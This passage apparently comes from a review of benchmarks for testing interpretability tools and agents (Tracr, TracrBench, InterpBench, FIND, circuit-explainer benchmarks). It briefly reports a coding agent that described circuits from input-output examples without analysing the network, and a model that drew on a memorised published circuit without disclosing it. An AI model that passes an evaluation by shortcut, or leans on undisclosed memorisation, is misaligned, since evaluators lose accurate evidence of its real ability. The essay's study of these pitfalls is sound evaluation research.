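The difference may not matter for a function with 144 possible inputs, since either description predicts the outputs perfectly. It is more likely to matter for a language model, which nobody can test on every input, because two mechanisms that agree on all the tested inputs may disagree on others. Someone who wants to edit a network also has to know which steps it performs. ORACLE partly addresses this by showing intermediate values, but its algorithms and circuits are not neural networks.

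### Transformers with known steps

To test tools that read a network's internals, researchers need networks whose steps they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that makes such networks without any training. It translates a program written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, into weights that make a transformer carry out the program.

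One program compiled with Tracr calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the text "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled transformer, a layer that processes each token separately first marks every x with 1 and everything else with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions, then averages the marks up to the current token. Tracr reserves a separate part of the network's internal memory for each quantity, so researchers can check whether a tool finds the marks, and in the right layer.

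Writing RASP programs is slow, so Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to have language models do it in *TracrBench*. Their dataset has 121 programs, each with a compiled transformer. GPT-4 wrote 49 correctly, and the researchers wrote the other 72 by hand. Each program had to give the right output on 1,000 test inputs, both as code and as a transformer.

Compiled transformers are quite unlike trained ones, since most of their weights are zero and they keep every quantity separate. A tool that interprets them easily might therefore fail on a trained one. Thurnherr and Scheurer accept this but argue that a tool that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so failure on TracrBench is informative. But a tool designed for trained networks, whose activations represent quantities that overlap, might depend on patterns that compiled networks lack.

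In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to follow steps chosen in advance. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small. The training builds on an existing method that assigns each step of a program to a component of the network. During training, the method replaces that component's activation with its activation from another input, and penalises the network unless the output changes as the program predicts.

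The weakness of this method is that it ignores components without an assigned step. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2 in a single component. Suppose that the first component does compute 3x + 2, but a second computes x, a third computes −x, and the network adds all three. The extra parts cancel out, so at x = 5 the network gives the correct output, 17 + 5 − 5 = 17. If researchers replace the first component's value with its value at x = 10, the output becomes 32, as expected. But if they do the same to the second component, the output becomes 17 + 10 − 5 = 22, although that component should have no effect. The stricter method in InterpBench also replaces the values of unassigned components and penalises any change in the output.

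These planted circuits have already helped to distinguish ACDC from Subnetwork Probing, two tools that search a network for the components behind a behaviour. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had traced by hand, found little difference between them, but ACDC was clearly better on 16 of InterpBench's networks. However, when Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of replacing them with activations from other inputs, some components outside the planted circuits also affected the output. They say that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but also that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

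InterpBench tests whether a tool finds the right components, but Gupta and colleagues say it can't evaluate descriptions in words, which FIND can. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* adds written descriptions of what 163 components do in 84 of the networks. An agent receives the circuit and five input-output examples, and must describe what each component does and what the whole circuit computes. Of the four models tested in the researchers' own agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on both parts. Its descriptions of the whole task were 83% correct, but its component descriptions scored only 0.59 out of 1.

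The researchers also ran Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, on 31 of the tasks. It described the whole task correctly as often as their own agent did with the same model. But in four cases it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network, and in another 12 it looked at the network without intervening on it. The benchmark was built to test whether agents can analyze a network's internals, but only the component descriptions require this. An agent can describe the whole task correctly while treating the network as a black box.

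### Longer inputs

FIND's numeric functions take one number, and its synthetic neurons take one word at a time. But a component of a language model responds to a token together with the text before it. For example, one circuit in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some of its attention heads detect that John appears twice, and others copy the remaining name, Mary. These heads would have nothing to detect or copy if they were given a single word.

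Longer inputs also require a different search method. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 inputs of one token and about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten. An interpreter can learn a lot about a synthetic neuron by trying a hundred assorted words, but a hundred assorted sentences would reveal little about a head that tracks repeated names. Changing one detail of a sentence at a time works better. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested whether a head's behaviour depended on the act of giving by writing a sentence about talking instead, but it also changed the names and the place, so a different result could have had several causes.

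FIND could use sentences as inputs without much redesign. The script for a synthetic neuron inserts the input into Vicuna's instruction, so the hidden concept could be a property of a whole passage, such as giving the wrong year for a historical event, as in OpenAI's neuron puzzles. But Vicuna would need accurate information about when the events happened, and each mistake would make the neuron's behaviour match its label less closely. Compiled programs don't have this problem, and many of them produce outputs that depend on a whole sequence. But TracrBench's inputs are lists of at most ten items, far shorter than the texts language models process.

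### Functions with no short description

Every function in FIND began as a short phrase or formula, so a good short description always exists. Components of real networks may not have one. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a single neuron or attention head can respond to several unrelated things, and networks may use concepts unfamiliar to people.

FIND never rewards an interpreter for reporting that it found no simple rule, which favours tools that always produce a tidy answer. Such answers may be unreliable. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which people looked for what the most activating texts had in common. Their answers for the same part of the model's activations differed dramatically depending on which collection the texts came from. Earlier research had found that this approach often gives plausible descriptions even for arbitrary combinations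 of neurons.

A benchmark could include decoys, which are functions with no pattern to find, to test whether an interpreter invents one. Suppose the builders choose one word in ten at random, and the function always gives those words high outputs. An interpreter that queries 30 words will find about three high ones. If they are "piano", "salmon" and "map", it might report that the function responds to things that have scales. It could check this by querying "lizard" and "thermometer", and there is a 99% chance that at least one would give a low output. An interpreter that only receives exemplars could not make this check. The correct answer would be that no short description fits, and the benchmark would have to give credit for it.

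FIND's single-concept neurons probably resemble the features found by sparse autoencoders more than they resemble real neurons, because many of those features are easy to describe. Researchers often use these autoencoders to re-express a network's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. But an autoencoder may have no clear feature for a concept that matters to researchers, because its features depend on the text used to train it. In one case that Sharkey and colleagues cite, autoencoders trained on general text usually had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats did.

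### Familiar concepts

The concepts behind FIND's synthetic neurons, such as chess, insects and climate, are Wikidata topics that any language model can describe well. Once an interpreter finds a word with a high output, it can often guess the concept. An interpreter given the list of 140 concepts could in principle identify any of them from eight yes-or-no results, because eight results can distinguish 256 possibilities.

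Schwettmann and colleagues use real-world topics, including sensitive ones such as the Holocaust, because networks trained on real-world data have behaviours that involve them. This justifies including familiar concepts but not leaving out strange ones, which some networks also learn. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that rely more on an elephant's hide than on its shape, and models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. An interpreter that saw only photographs of anglers with their catch would naturally write "fish". FIND has no synthetic neuron designed so that the obvious label is wrong.

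The builders could add functions that attach an odd condition to an ordinary topic. A function might respond to animals only if their names have an even number of letters, so that "lion" and "rabbit" score high but "dog" and "tiger" score low. A word list and a few lines of code could compute this exactly, without Vicuna. Real neurons probably don't count letters this way, so the function would imitate them poorly. It would still test whether an interpreter follows its evidence when the natural guess, "animals", explains only half of it.

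### Exceptions nobody planned

FIND states in its prompts that a function may have an exception, and its exceptions follow a fixed pattern. It corrupts a numeric function inside or outside a single interval, so it doesn't test exceptions such as a change only on multiples of seven. A corrupted relation function returns "undefined" for one category of input. A real model that is unreliable on South American cities would be more likely to return the wrong city, which is much harder to notice than "undefined".

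The hints make the task fairer, since no interpreter can search for every possible exception. They also make failures more informative. GPT-4 missed almost all of the exceptions in the relation functions even though the prompt included a hint that there might be some. It would presumably have done no better without the hint, or with exceptions that looked like ordinary answers.

The answer key omits biases that Vicuna acquired in training, as Schwettmann and colleagues concede, but evaluators could check an interpreter's claim about one. If the interpreter reported that the mathematics neuron responds more strongly to men, they could run the names of 50 male and 50 female mathematicians of similar fame through the function and compare the outputs. Evaluators could then give credit for real discoveries, but they could not measure how many biases an interpreter had missed.

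### Published circuits as an answer key

The obvious alternative to synthetic functions is to test interpreters on parts of real networks that people have already explained. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* did this with six published circuit analyses, in models from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-7B. For each explanation, the judge chose from two to seven published roles, so guessing would be right about half the time on the smallest set.

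Some of the published roles turned out to be doubtful. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, earlier researchers had labelled one attention head a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern, so the researchers examined the head on 150 more texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the label. Several heads in a circuit that tracks which object is in which box also didn't consistently match their published descriptions.

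Memorisation is another problem. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, already knew the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. This was easy to overlook during the tests because Claude never said it recognised the task, usually used its own wording, and still made mistakes. However, one explanation used the phrase "name mover", a term from the original paper. On the box-tracking task, Claude didn't say it knew the published findings, but it could guess a similar algorithm without running any experiments.

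The researchers therefore tried a score that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output, so the heads that an agent groups together should be interchangeable. Scores range from −1 to 1. On five circuits, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. This test has no published answer to memorise, but it only covers the grouping, so an agent could group the right heads together and still describe all of them wrongly.

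If code defines a generated function, its correct label is not in doubt. For example, "3x + 4" exactly describes a function that computes 3x + 4. The labels for FIND's synthetic neurons are less certain, since Vicuna's behaviour may not match them. The answer is also much harder to guess when a program has drawn the constants at random than when it is a familiar topic.

Generated functions avoid memorisation only while they are new. Schwettmann and colleagues released FIND's functions in 2023, along with complete records of their agents' attempts, so later models may have trained on both. CodeARC's public exercises carry the same risk. Remembering even just the list of 140 concepts could help a model, because it could query one typical word for each in a single call and look for the high outputs. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* left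 out the circuit that Claude had memorised, but the paper's labels are now public too, so future models could learn those.

Researchers could use FIND's generator to check whether a model has seen the benchmark's functions before, which is not possible with published circuits. They could test the model on old and new numeric and string functions drawn with the same settings, and a much higher score on the old ones would suggest that it had seen them. New synthetic neurons would take more work, because someone would have to choose concepts that are not on the published list, collect words that people associate with each, and check that Vicuna responds to them.
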